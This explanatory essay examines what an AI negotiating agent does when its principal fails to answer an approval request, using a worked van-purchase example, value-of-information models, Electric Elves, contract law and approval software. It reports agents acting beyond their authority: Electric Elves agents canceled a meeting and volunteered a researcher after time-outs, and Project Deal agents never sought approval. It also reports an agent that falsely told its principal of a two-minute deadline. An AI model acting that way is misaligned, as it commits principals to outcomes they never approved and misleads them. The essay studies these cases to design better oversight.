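# What an AI negotiator should do when its principal does not answer

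## When an agent needs an answer and none comes

An AI negotiating agent is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that bargains with another party for a person or organisation, called its principal. It writes messages, makes and answers offers, and in some set-ups can close a deal that the principal must then honour. The term "principal" comes from the law of agency, which governs brokers, estate agents and others who act in another's name. The principal gains from a good price and loses from a bad one. The other party is called the counterpart and may be a person or a second agent.

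Agents of this kind already buy and sell things. Fortune's *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025) describes a CarEdge service whose agent handles all correspondence with car dealers while the customer stays anonymous until she is ready to buy. In the trade newsletter Dealership Guy, *First publicly known agent-to-agent car deal goes down in Salt Lake City* (2026) reports a sale with agents on both sides, though the claim that it was the first rests on the seller's own inquiries. A better documented case is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which the AI company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees for a week. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in all, and once trading had begun they never went back to the employees for advice or approval. Anthropic adds in a footnote that it doesn't think agents should work this way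 in the real world.

In other designs, the agent can consult its principal during the negotiation. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents negotiation games in which, at each turn, the agent can make a proposal, accept the current one or privately ask its principal a question. If the agent accepts, the principal must still consent before the deal is final.

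### What the agent may decide, and why it asks

A mandate is the authority that the principal gives the agent in advance: what it may agree to, up to what price and until when. It can be a line in a prompt, a table of thresholds in purchasing software or, in some payment systems, a cryptographically signed record. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tests a simple mandate with agents that pursue refunds, deposits and sales. Each agent gets two figures. It may accept an offer at or above the upper figure on its own, must never accept one below the lower figure, and must ask the principal before accepting anything in between. Liu counts accepting an in-between offer without approval as a breach of authority, even if the principal would have been happy with the terms. For a buyer the limits are reversed, so the agent may accept a price at or below the lower figure on its own but never one above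 the upper figure.

An agent most obviously needs to ask its principal when a price falls outside its limits. *GAIA* (Zhao and Li, 2025), a design for agents that screen and bargain with suppliers and job candidates, gives the example of an agent that may discuss prices between $50,000 and $60,000 and has to check with its principal when the supplier wants $62,000. If the supplier asks for a custom warranty, the agent has to check even when the price is fine, because it has no authority to agree to warranties. It also has to check when two or three rounds have produced nothing new, or when the counterpart seems to be trying to get confidential information.

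Sometimes the agent lacks a fact that only the principal knows. One of the agents in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The agent had only an interview of less than ten minutes to go on, and evidently didn't know about the first snowboard. This reason for asking is the easiest to overlook, because an agent can check a price against a ceiling but can't look up a fact it doesn't know is missing. Even if it notices that the fact is missing, it can't get it by bargaining harder.

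Much of the published work covers how an agent asks its principal a question, but not what it should do if no answer comes. GAIA's escalation routine logs the request, notifies the principal and pauses. Zhao and Li mention time-out policies only as a possible extension, and their own example is of a counterpart, rather than a principal, who hasn't replied for three days. In Liu's tests the simulated principal always answers, so asking uses only one turn out of a maximum of ten.

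*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes Electric Elves, software agents that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunches and found speakers for a research group at the University of Southern California. In an early version, an agent that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for his answer while his colleagues wasted time at the meeting place. The researchers then had the agent act alone if the user didn't answer within five minutes. This improved performance, but after one time-out an agent canceled the group's weekly research meeting, and after another an agent volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give. The colleagues these agents dealt with wanted the meeting to go well, whereas a negotiator's counterpart may profit from the silence.

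### Two clocks

Once the agent asks its principal for an answer, two time limits apply. The counterpart's offer stays open for a limited time, and the principal has a set period to answer, called the response window, before a default rule applies. If she doesn't answer within that window, the pending deal is rejected under default-reject and accepted under default-accept.

The principal, or whoever wrote her software, sets how long the agent waits for her answer, and often the same setting applies to every deal. A sample program in Temporal's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* stops waiting for the human after five minutes by default, while the advertising software in IAB Tech Lab's *Approval & Human-in-the-Loop* allows 24 hours. The counterpart decides how long the offer stays open, and may be vague about the deadline or misstate it. One of Liu's scripted counterparts presses the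 agent with an "exploding" offer that in fact keeps improving. Agents misstate deadlines too. Pan and colleagues record one that told its principal it would finalise the deal unless she objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit.

A default rule matters only when the offer can run out before the principal answers. Suppose a seller has promised to keep a price until Friday and the principal will answer by Thursday. The agent can wait for her decision, so the default rule never applies. But if the offer lapses on Wednesday, an agent that does nothing loses it, which amounts to default-reject even if nobody has written a rule. (An offer that gets worse by the day counts here as one that has run out on its old terms.) The agent rarely knows either date for certain. At best, it can estimate the survival probability, the chance that the offer is still open when the principal's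 answer arrives.

The one exception comes from setting too short a window for the principal's reply. If the window closes after five minutes but the price is good until Friday, the default rule settles a deal that the principal had days to consider. A sensible window would last almost as long as the offer, which a fixed timer would match only by luck.

In a negotiation, unlike in most delegated work, a late answer may be useless, because the counterpart can sell to someone else. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model one person who checks on several agents from time to time and answers at most one question in each period. The model penalizes every period of waiting, more heavily for urgent tasks. But a late answer is still useful there, because a question stays pending until she answers it or the agent finds the answer in its records, and no offer expires in the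 meantime.

### Three kinds of silence

A principal may be silent because she is unreachable, for example asleep or on a plane, and has not seen the question. The agent then can't infer anything about what she wants from her silence, though it can often predict when the silence will end.

A slow principal intends to answer but has not yet done so. She may be checking a figure or handling other requests first. Waiting another hour or sending a reminder could well bring the decision.

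If the principal has seen the request and ignored it, more waiting will probably bring nothing, and her silence is hard to interpret. She might trust the agent to proceed, think the answer is obviously no, or have stopped reading such messages. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* notes that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval when a task takes dozens of actions. An agent that treats this kind of silence as consent may be assuming she made a decision when she was only tired of being asked.

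The agent often cannot tell which of these it faces. Scerri and colleagues point out that an agent that hands over a decision by email may not know whether the user has read it, or even whether he knows the decision is his. Some of their users carried GPS devices, but the agents were still quite uncertain about where people were, let alone what they intended. A flight in the calendar helps. A read receipt helps somewhat, since it shows that someone opened the message, but not whether she thought about it. The principal has to choose her default rule beforehand, and unless the agent can tell the cases apart, the same rule will cover her flight, her busy afternoon and the week in which she stopped looking at notifications.

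### The van

Suppose a woman who runs a small business has an agent looking for a used van, and a seller offers it one for $18,000. The van is worth $20,000 to her with probability 0.7 and $15,000 with probability 0.3, depending on whether a customer has renewed a delivery contract, which only she knows. The agent knows the probabilities, but its mandate does not let it close at this price without her. It sends her a question, but she is on a flight and does not see it.

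The seller has not promised to hold the van for her. He would accept as little as $16,000, but the agent does not know this. If they make no deal, she keeps her money and goes without this van, and he keeps the van and can look for another buyer. This outcome is called the disagreement point.

The van is worth buying at the asking price if the contract is renewed, but not even at the seller's lowest price if it isn't. So even if the agent negotiates the seller down to that lowest price, it still needs her answer.

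### Four courses

The agent can do one of four things while she is in the air:

- It can hold the deal, keeping it pending, neither accepted nor declined, and try to get the seller to wait until she lands.
- It can decline, which leaves both sides at the disagreement point and leaves her free to look for another van.
- It can proceed within limits that she set before she left, buying only if the offer meets conditions she wrote for a case like this.
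- It can accept subject to a later objection, concluding the purchase now and giving her an undo window, a period after acceptance in which she may cancel at a known cost.

People who favour different courses tend to disagree about the latency cost, which is whatever the principal loses through vanished deals, worse terms or payments to keep an offer open because her answer comes late. If most sellers will wait for a flight to land, she loses almost nothing when the agent holds, and the other courses address a rare problem. If vans at this price sell within the hour, holding will usually have the same result as declining, only later.

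They also disagree about how well agents act without an answer. Wide limits make sense if an agent keeps to its mandate and correctly judges what its principal wants. The duplicate snowboard shows that an agent can misjudge what its principal wants, and the same mistake with a van would cost much more, particularly if the seller would not take it back.

The remaining dispute is over who gains when the counterpart knows what the agent will do if its principal does not answer. Suppose the seller learns that the purchase goes through at $18,000 unless the buyer objects. He then has little reason to lower his price towards $16,000, and some reason to make his offer just after her plane has left. If he learns instead that her silence ends the deal, he may keep the offer open for longer, or he may decide that an agent that cannot accept without her approval is not worth his time and sell the van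 to someone else.

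## The case for holding the deal open and buying time

The case for holding the deal open is that the principal knows things the agent doesn't. In the van example, she knows whether her customer has renewed the delivery contract. If the van is still for sale when she lands, she can use that knowledge to decide, so it may be worth risking the loss of the van to get her answer, and the agent can calculate how much risk is worth taking.

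### What her answer is worth

Suppose the agent were free to buy the van now for $18,000. Its principal would gain $2,000 if the customer has renewed, which has probability 0.7, and lose $3,000 if he hasn't. Buying without her answer is therefore worth $500 on average, and declining is worth nothing. If the agent holds and the van is still available when she answers, she buys only if the customer has renewed, which is worth 0.7 × $2,000, or $1,400. If someone else buys the van first, she is left at the disagreement point and neither gains nor loses anything. So holding is worth $1,400 times the probability that the van is still available when she answers.

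Holding the deal open beats buying now whenever the probability that the van will still be available when the principal answers exceeds 500/1,400, or about 0.357. The agent can therefore be right to wait even when the van will probably be gone by then. Holding also beats declining whenever that probability is above zero, provided that waiting costs nothing.

To turn this into hours, the agent needs a model of how offers disappear over time. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, meaning that an unsold van is equally likely to sell in the next hour however long it has been on the market. With a hazard rate of λ per hour, the probability that the van is still available after t hours is e^(−λt). At 10% an hour, this probability takes about 10.3 hours to fall to 0.357, which is long enough for most flights. At 50% an hour, it takes about 2 hours.

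These limits depend heavily on how sure the agent is about the contract:

| Chance that the customer has renewed | Worth of buying now | Worth of holding if the van is sure to survive | Break-even survival probability | Longest wait at 10% an hour | Longest wait at 50% an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $0 | $1,200 | 0 | no limit | no limit |
| 0.7 | $500 | $1,400 | 0.357 | 10.3 hours | 2.1 hours |
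| 0.8 | $1,000 | $1,600 | 0.625 | 4.7 hours | 0.9 hours |
| 0.9 | $1,500 | $1,800 | 0.833 | 1.8 hours | 0.4 hours |

At 0.6, the possible gain and loss from buying without her answer cancel out, so the agent gives up nothing by waiting. At 0.9, it can guess what she would say, and a two-hour wait costs more than her answer is worth, even in the slower market. This assumes that the seller will ask the same price when she lands and charge nothing for waiting, but he may not.

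### When a question is worth asking

If the van is sure to survive, her answer raises the value of the deal from $500 to $1,400. Decision theorists call this $900 difference the value of information. An agent that reasons this way asks a question when the value of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966), and gives interruption and delay as examples of those drawbacks. Two models built for negotiating agents penalize only the interruption.

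*Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* (Baarslag and Gerding, 2015) describes an agent with a list of possible deals. For each deal, the agent has an estimate of the chance that the counterpart would accept it and a probability distribution for its worth to the user. The agent can ask the user for the exact worth of any deal, but each question bothers her. It tries to maximize the worth of the final outcome, whether or not there is a deal, minus the total bother of its questions.

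Computing the best course of questioning directly becomes intractable even with a moderate number of deals. Baarslag and Gerding get around this by showing that the problem has the same form as one Weitzman solved in 1979, about a searcher who pays to open boxes with unknown prizes. Each deal that the agent hasn't asked about gets an index z, which is the sure payoff that would leave the agent indifferent between taking it and paying for the answer first. If x is the payoff from proposing the deal, allowing for the chance that the counterpart refuses it, and c is the cost of the question, then z solves

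E[max(x − z, 0)] = c.

The agent asks about the deal with the highest index and repeats this until no remaining index is higher than the value of the best option it already knows.

In one example, an agent buying software for a user called Alice has two proposals from the supplier. One could be worth anything from 0 to 1 to her and the other between 0.4 and 0.6, and each question the agent asks her reduces her payoff by 0.2. The two proposals have the same average value, but the agent should ask about the riskier one first because it might be worth much more than the average. The riskier proposal has an index of 0.37 and the safer one 0.30. A third deal, which Alice would like a lot but the supplier has only an even chance of accepting, has an index of 0.325. If the riskier proposal turns out to be worth more than 0.325, the agent takes it and asks nothing else.

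Baarslag and Gerding tested the rule in 200 simulated scenarios with ten possible deals each. At question costs between 0.1 and 0.7, it beat several simpler policies, including asking about everything and asking about whichever deal looked best on average. When a question cost more than about 0.65, the agent did best to ask nothing, which meant breaking off the talks. Baarslag and Gerding don't let the agent propose or accept a deal whose worth it doesn't know, so an agent built this way could only decline if it got no answer.

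*The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017) drops that restriction. Its agent plans a series of offers to make until the counterpart accepts one, and can include deals whose worth it only estimates. It chooses the plan with the highest expected worth, given its uncertainty about what the counterpart will accept and what the user wants. The gain from a question is the average worth of the agent's best plans after each possible answer, minus the worth of its best plan without asking. The agent asks the question whose gain most exceeds the penalty for asking it, and stops asking when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. It looks only one question ahead because finding the best series of questions is intractable.

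A question is worth nothing under this rule if every answer would lead to the same plan. If the van cost $14,000, the agent would have no reason to ask about the contract, because she would want the van either way. At $18,000, the answer determines whether she wants the van, and it's worth $900 to an agent that could otherwise buy without it. Under Baarslag and Gerding's rule, the same answer would be worth $1,400, because the agent's only alternative would be to walk away.

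Baarslag and Kaisers tested their agent on three scenarios from a 2012 competition for negotiating agents, with a limit of ten rounds. Each question to the user carried a penalty. At every penalty level, the agent did better than agents that chose questions to narrow down the user's preferences as fast as possible, whether or not the answers mattered for the deal. It also did significantly better than an agent that never asked, as long as the penalty per question was less than 6% of the best attainable result. Above that level, asking had no clear advantage over relying on the agent's existing estimates.

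Both models account for the user's effort but not for delay. In both, the user answers at once, and in the scenarios that Baarslag and Kaisers chose, a late agreement is worth as much as an early one. For agents built on language models, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, likewise weigh the expected gain from a question against the mental effort of answering it. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules in four domains, including flight booking and online shopping. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds that acting without asking may be best when the user can easily correct the result, which is also the main argument for accepting first and letting the principal object later.

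To account for delay in the van example, let s be the survival probability and c the burden on her of answering, in dollars. Asking and holding is then worth $1,400 × s − c, and the agent should do it when this exceeds the $500 from buying blind. If the survival probability is 0.6, asking is worthwhile only when c is less than $340. If it is 0.3, asking isn't worthwhile even when she doesn't mind the interruption.

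### Electric Elves and the planned sequence

The agent can still act while it waits, so a calculation made at the start can't settle everything it should do. Scerri and colleagues, in an article on the Electric Elves office agents that first appeared in 2002, argue that earlier researchers were wrong to treat the problem as a single choice between asking and acting. Many of those researchers had assumed that the user would answer promptly, in which case an agent only has to compare its own judgment with the user's and doesn't need a plan for getting no answer.

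The first version of Electric Elves worked much like this. For each decision, the agent recorded about a dozen facts and asked the user what he wanted done and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the replies it learned one set of rules for what to do and another for when to leave the decision to him. Besides the errors after time-outs, Scerri and colleagues report two that had little to do with silence. One agent canceled a meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralized from its training examples. Another delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It applied a learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.

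Scerri and colleagues conclude that the agents should have considered how much harm a wrong decision would do before deciding. When a time-out forced a bad choice, a short postponement would have given the user more time and done little harm. The agent that postponed 50 times, a little each time, should have planned ahead and postponed once for longer.

They therefore replace the single choice with a sequence of steps, planned in advance, which the agent follows until somebody makes the decision. In an A step the agent decides, in an H step it hands the decision to a human, and in a D step it buys time by changing an arrangement with others, such as the hour of a meeting. A number in brackets is a time limit, so the system with the five-minute time-out followed H(5)A.

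In the sequence ADAH, the agent first tries to make the decision itself. If it can't, it gets more time and tries again, and if that fails too, it hands the decision to the human and waits. With the van, the agent would first check its mandate and find that it doesn't cover the price. It would then ask the seller to wait until evening and meanwhile search its principal's records for some sign of the renewal, in case she had authorized it to buy on that evidence. It would send her the question only if it found nothing.

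To compare sequences, Scerri and colleagues compute an expected utility for each:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt

P(t) is the probability density of getting a decision at time t from whoever then has control. EQ(t) is the expected quality of that decision, and W(t) is the value lost by leaving the matter open until then. The integral runs over all the times the decision might come. A D step loses a fixed amount of value and sets the clock for W back, so if the agent postpones a meeting by 15 minutes, the loss from waiting then grows as if it were 15 minutes earlier. For the van, the quality of the decision is $1,400 if she makes it and $500 if the agent does, and the loss from waiting comes from the growing chance that someone else has bought it.

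Under the formula, the agent should take a decision back once the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the user's decision and its own. The formula also implies that if losses from waiting grow steadily and the user is as likely to answer in the next minute as in the last, an agent that was right to ask should never take the decision back.

Suppose the principal in the van example is busy rather than on a flight, and might answer at any moment. If she answers at a constant rate ρ per hour and vans sell at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance that she answers before another buyer takes the van is ρ/(ρ + λ). This exceeds 0.357 if her average time to answer is less than 1.8 times the average time a van stays on the market. If vans sell in ten hours on average, her average time to answer must be under 18 hours. Because both rates are constant, an hour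 of silence doesn't change this comparison, so if the agent was right to start waiting, it should keep waiting.

In practice, the agent can usually learn something from silence. After a day without a reply, the principal is more likely to have ignored the message than to be still thinking about it, and the seller may be losing patience. Either would be a good reason to end the hold, but an agent that waits for a fixed time takes neither into account.

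Scerri and colleagues worked out the expected utilities for meetings of different kinds. They assumed that users took five minutes on average to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device, and that the cost of keeping a meeting waiting grew exponentially. Three of their six cases were:

| Meeting and user | Agent decides alone (A) | Ask and wait (H) | Ask, then decide (HA) | Ask, buy time, then decide (HDA) |
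|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | about −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | about −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Asking first and deciding later was better than deciding alone in five of the six cases, and equally good in the sixth. Waiting indefinitely was disastrous in all six, but these figures are based on exponential costs and would greatly overstate the harm in most negotiations, where the principal loses only the deal when an offer lapses.

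The figures give only weak support for buying time. Adding a D step helped very slightly when the user was in the office before a small meeting, and made things worse in the other five cases. According to Scerri and colleagues, a delay is most useful when the chance of an answer is neither very low nor very high. If the user is unlikely to respond at all, the agent gives something up for the extra time and gets nothing in return, and if he is about to respond anyway, the agent doesn't need the time. Still, the agents in actual use often bought time, frequently before they asked. One reason, which the simple model leaves out, is that users moved around, so an agent could learn more about their plans by waiting.

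The researchers' working system used a Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations the agent might be in and the chances of moving from one to another. A program then computes the best action in each situation. The model covered 2,800 situations for every meeting and ruled out postponing the same meeting a fourth time. Users could forbid particular actions, and some told their agents never to move a meeting to lunchtime. *Improving adjustable autonomy strategies for time critical domains*, which takes a different approach to the same kind of reasoning, argues that algorithms that divide time into steps run slowly and hand over control at the wrong moments. This could matter if an offer can lapse between two steps.

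Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were late or canceled, and the agents usually arranged at least half of the delays on their own. None of the earlier disasters happened again. This is encouraging, but the users were members of the researchers' own group, and the researchers concede that subjective feedback makes it hard to tell whether the agents' decisions were the best possible. In *Electric Elves* (2008), a look back at what went wrong, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues recall that they had set out to study how agents coordinate and had not anticipated the question of when an agent should act alone.

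Scerri and colleagues also varied the penalty for postponing a meeting and counted the situations in which the agent would ask its user. It asked most often when the penalty was moderate. When the penalty was small, mistakes mattered little, so the agent decided for itself. When the penalty was very large, the agent could be confident that it shouldn't postpone, so again it didn't ask.

Something similar would happen with the van. If the seller will wait for free, the agent can ask him to. If he wants $1,000 to wait, the agent can refuse on its own, because having its principal's answer is worth only $900 more than buying without it. At $400 the choice is harder, and the agent can't reach her to ask. It would help if she decided before leaving how much the agent may spend on waiting.

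### Buying time from a seller

Unlike the colleagues in Electric Elves, a seller may refuse to wait or want something in return. A negotiator can still buy time in several ways, and the van example gives a rough idea of what each could be worth. Suppose her flight lasts six hours and vans sell at the slower rate of 10% an hour. The van then has a 55% chance of still being available, and simply holding is worth about $770.

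The cheapest way to hold the deal open is to ask the seller for an extension. If he firmly promises to keep the van until she lands, holding is worth the full $1,400, so the promise is worth up to $630. If he promises only three hours, the van is at risk for the other three and holding is worth about $1,040. In the faster market, where vans sell at 50% an hour, holding without a promise is worth only about $70, and the agent would do better to buy blind if it could. A promise to wait until she lands would be worth $900 in that market. But the seller may agree to keep the van and then sell it to the next person with cash.

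The agent can also agree on the terms subject to approval. It settles the price and collection date with the seller and makes clear that there is no sale until its principal says yes. This gives the seller a reason to wait, since only her approval is missing, and it saves another round of bargaining when she lands. But he can still sell to someone else unless he has promised not to. This is easily confused with accepting the deal subject to her later objection, which would commit her to buying the van if she said nothing.

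A deposit makes the seller more likely to keep his promise. Suppose he takes $200, which counts toward the price if she buys and which he keeps if she doesn't. She forfeits it only if the customer hasn't renewed, so it costs her $60 on average, and holding is worth $1,340, far better than waiting six hours and risking the loss of the van. But the agent needs authority to spend the money, and the deposit would be a poor investment if she were unlikely to answer even after landing.

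Finally, the agent can ask a deputy, such as a business partner whom she has authorized to approve purchases. The sequences that Scerri and colleagues describe can include any number of people able to make the decision, so an agent can try someone who knows less but answers sooner. Suppose the partner answers immediately and is right about the contract nine times out of ten, whether or not the customer has renewed. Following his advice is worth $1,170 on average, $400 more than holding for six hours without a promise. A bookkeeper who could tell the agent about the contract but couldn't approve the purchase would be less useful, because the agent would still have no authority to buy.

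The agent can also combine these methods. It could ask the seller for three hours, try to reach the partner during that time, and offer a deposit only if the partner doesn't answer. Asking for one hour six times would be unwise, because each request tries the seller's patience further. The 50 postponements at the University of Southern California must have had the same effect.

### How the hold ends

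The principal won't always decide better than the agent, though the argument so far has assumed so. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) cites simulations of disaster response in which human advice sometimes made a team of agents perform worse. A human there may understand the overall situation but lack an accurate, up-to-date view of what each agent is facing. The van's buyer could have a similar problem. She knows about the contract, but if she answers from the airport without reading the seller's messages, she may not know that the van has a cracked windshield. The agent should send her the relevant facts with the question, because she will need them to make use of the extra time.

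Waiting for the business owner on one deal can also slow down her answers on others. Scerri and colleagues note that an agent which hands many decisions to one user is less likely to get a prompt answer to any of them. If she comes home to a dozen held deals, the van may be gone before she gets to that one.

The most serious objection is that holding only postpones the decision about what to do when the principal doesn't answer. The agent can extend an offer, put down a deposit and try to reach the partner, and still have no answer when the time runs out. If it then does nothing, the offer lapses and the result is the same as if it had declined, except that it has spent the deposit and taken up the seller's time.

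A supporter of holding can accept this but reply that the agent should choose its last step before it starts to wait. The Electric Elves results support this. For most decisions about meetings, the best sequences ended with the agent deciding, and those that left the user in control indefinitely did very badly. In 70% of a set of randomly generated cases, the best sequence involved more than one transfer of control. It was usually best just to hand the decision to the most capable person when waiting did very little harm, but to give that person a short time to answer and then act when waiting did a lot of harm.

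The value of waiting also depends on the last step. Suppose the seller has firmly promised to keep the van until midnight, and there is an even chance that the principal will answer by then. If the agent declines at midnight, the hold is worth half of $1,400, or $700. If it buys the van instead, the hold is worth $950, because the purchase still brings in $500 on average in the half of cases where she stays silent. (This assumes that she is no more likely to be silent when the customer hasn't renewed.) But in 15% of all cases, buying at midnight leaves her with a van worth $3,000 less to her than she paid for it. The other three positions differ on whether the agent should take that chance, and on whose authority.

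## The case for declining when no answer comes

An agent that has run out of time can end the negotiation without a deal. People who favour this argue that no one should have to pay for a van she never agreed to buy. They also argue that a lost deal is usually easier to repair than an unwanted one, because the buyer can look for another van instead of having to find someone who will take the wrong one.

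Under default-reject, the agent also doesn't have to work out why the principal is silent, because she owes the seller nothing whatever the reason.

In the van example, declining can be worth more on average than buying without her answer, because she may find another van after she lands. Buying without her answer is worth $500 on average, and declining is worth $0 if she finds no other van. If she has a probability q of finding an equally good one at the same price, she can then use what she knows about the delivery contract, so declining is worth $1,400 × q on average. That exceeds $500 when q is above 0.357.

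The harm from an unwanted van depends on the resale market. If she could resell the van for $17,000, she would lose $1,000 instead of $3,000 when the customer hasn't renewed, and buying without an answer would be worth $1,100. Declining would then be better only if q were above about 0.79. So the claim about repair is strongest when similar offers come up often and the purchase is hard to resell, as with a year's software licences, and weakest for a rare item that many people want.

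### Refusal unless someone has given permission

Computer security has had a rule of this kind since the 1960s, called fail-safe defaults. A system should refuse access to a file unless someone has explicitly allowed it. The designers of a large system will always overlook some cases. If they forget to grant a permission, a user who needs the file complains and they correct the mistake. If the system allowed access by default, an intruder could exploit anything they forgot to forbid, perhaps without anyone noticing.

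Approval requests can also fail to reach the principal. The agent may send its question to an old address, or the notification may never arrive on her phone. A lost request can't commit her to anything under default-reject, whereas an agent following default-accept would buy the van because its question got lost.

The comparison with file permissions is weaker because a wrongly declined deal is harder to notice and to reverse. A user who can't open a file complains to the people who run the system, and can open it as soon as someone corrects the permission. If the agent buys a van the principal didn't want, the purchase shows up on her bank statement. But if it declines one she did want, the seller finds another buyer, and she may never hear that she missed anything. If she does find out, the van may already be gone. An agent that declines by default should therefore report every deal that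 ended because nobody answered, so that the principal can tell whether her response window is too short.

### Silence in contract law

Contract law has a similar starting point. Under Article 18(1) of the CISG, the UN convention that governs many cross-border sales of goods, "Silence or inactivity does not in itself amount to acceptance." The digest of court decisions from the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL, 2004) cites Danish and Swiss rulings that found no acceptance in silence alone. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 2*, part of an intergovernmental institute's model contract rules, explains that the recipient of an offer is free to ignore it because the other party took the initiative. A seller can't change this by writing in the offer that he will treat silence as a yes.

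In the United States, section 69 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the case law, has the same general rule with three exceptions. Silence can count as acceptance if someone takes the benefit of services she could have refused, knowing the provider expected payment. It can also count if the offeror gave her reason to think silence would be enough and she intended her silence as acceptance. Finally, it can count if previous dealings make it reasonable to expect her to speak up if she doesn't want the deal.

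The Idaho Court of Appeals considered when silence can count as acceptance in *Vogt v. Madden* (1985). Harold Vogt had farmed seventy acres of the Maddens' land for two years, sharing the profits, and told Bob Madden that he planned to grow beans there in the third. By Vogt's own account, Madden never said yes. Madden then leased the land to someone else, and a jury awarded Vogt $16,540 for the lost crop. The court reversed that part of the award. Because the two men had expressly agreed on each earlier season, Vogt had no reason from their past dealings to take silence for consent.

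These rules protect a person from the other side, but do little to cover what her own agent does. If the agent writes to the seller that she accepts, the seller has a statement of acceptance, and whether it binds her depends on the agent's authority. UNIDROIT's rules also let the parties agree that silence will count as acceptance. A principal who prefers default-accept can therefore arrange it, so the law supports default-reject mainly for people who have made no other arrangement.

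Even then, silence isn't always a safe way to decline. In *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway* (1919), a travelling salesman had taken a Tennessee storekeeper's order for goods that included 50 barrels of meal. Under the written terms, the order bound nobody until the salesman's company accepted it at its Memphis office. The company didn't answer for about 60 days, although the salesman visited the store as often as once a week, and prices rose by about half in that time. When the storekeeper asked for his meal, the company said it had not accepted the order. The Tennessee Supreme Court held that such a long delay was an acceptance. Chief Justice Lansden reasoned that otherwise a seller could keep buyers committed while it waited to see whether the deals would be profitable.

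The salesman was in much the same position as a negotiating agent whose principal doesn't answer, though a few hours of silence about a van are unlikely to bind anyone. The company could have avoided the dispute with a short letter. The agent should tell the seller at the start that there is no sale without its principal's approval, and repeat this when the deadline passes.

But the agent shouldn't send that refusal too early. Under UNIDROIT's rules, a rejection ends an offer even if the other side had promised to keep it open. In one of UNIDROIT's illustrations, a person with a firm two-week offer asks for partly different terms, the offeror doesn't agree, and the original offer ends before the two weeks are up. Just asking whether the price could come down wouldn't normally end the offer. An agent that declines as soon as its own timer runs out can lose an offer that would otherwise have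 stayed open.

### What the software does when nobody answers

The seller agent from IAB Tech Lab, a standards body for digital advertising, shows how default-reject works in practice. The principal here is a publisher with advertising space to sell, and the counterpart is a buyer whose own agent sends in a proposal. The process has five steps:

1. The publisher's AI agents evaluate the proposal and recommend accepting it, rejecting it or making a counteroffer.
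2. If the approval gate is on, the software saves the recommendation and sends the buyer the status "pending_approval".
3. An employee of the publisher, called the operator, can look up the waiting proposals. In the sample entry, the agents recommend accepting a deal worth $162,500.
4. The operator approves, rejects or changes the terms. A separate command then applies the decision and sends the buyer the result.
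5. If the operator does nothing for 24 hours, the request expires. An operator who tries to approve it after that gets an error.

The documentation describes no message to the buyer when a request expires, so the buyer's agent could keep waiting for a deal that nobody can approve any more. An operator who comes back late may not notice the expiry either, because the software leaves expired requests off the pending list and changes a request's status to "timed_out" only when someone looks it up. The software publishes events for requests, approvals and rejections, but the documentation lists none for time-outs.

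The refusal to accept a late decision is also stricter than it needs to be. It protects the publisher from a stale price, but the buyer may still want the deal. Under the CISG, an offeror can make a late acceptance effective by promptly notifying the other side. The software could do something similar by sending the buyer the late approval as a new offer.

All this applies only to publishers who have turned the gate on. According to IAB Tech Lab's *Configuration & Environment*, the gate is off by default and the list of decisions that need approval is empty. With the gate off, the software applies the agents' recommendation without review, so a publisher who installs it and changes nothing has agents that can accept proposals alone. This is the opposite of a fail-safe default. The organisation's buyer agent has a stricter check on vendors. According to *IAB Diligence Platform*, it blocks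 a deal if it can't reach the service that vets them, although a missing access key turns that check off too.

Time limits in other agent software vary widely, partly because some published figures are only examples. Temporal's sample program cancels the action after five minutes, but the platform can wait for days or indefinitely, and Temporal's *Detecting workflow failures* gives the default limit for a whole workflow as infinite. The seven days in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* also come from sample code, and developers can set waits of months or more. The underlying command defaults to 24 hours, according to the programming guide *Workflow steps and waits*. By contrast, Gloo's *Approval lifecycle* describes a product that itself rejects any request left open for seven days.

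| Software | Time limit | Kind of figure | What happens when it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAB Tech Lab seller agent, gate on | 24 hours | Product default | Request expires, late decisions fail |
| Temporal sample program | 5 minutes | Example | Program cancels the action |
| Temporal workflow | None | Product default | Workflow can keep waiting |
| Cloudflare approval sample | 7 days | Example | Sample reports escalation to a manager and stops with an error |
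| Cloudflare's underlying wait command | 24 hours | Product default | Error, which the developer must handle |
| Gloo approval gate | 7 days | Product rule | Software rejects the request |

Temporal's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows* warns that an approval request may go unanswered until the following week, or forever. With a 24-hour limit, a request that arrives at six on Friday evening expires on Saturday. An operator who comes in at nine on Monday would find that every weekend request from before nine on Sunday morning had expired. Default-reject with a limit like this turns away a large share of the weekend's business, even if the operator would have approved all of it.

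Developers can also choose a different outcome. The framework described in Agno's *Timeout* has an "on_timeout" setting that determines how the software resolves an unanswered request, and OpenClaw, another agent program, has a setting that can approve such a request.

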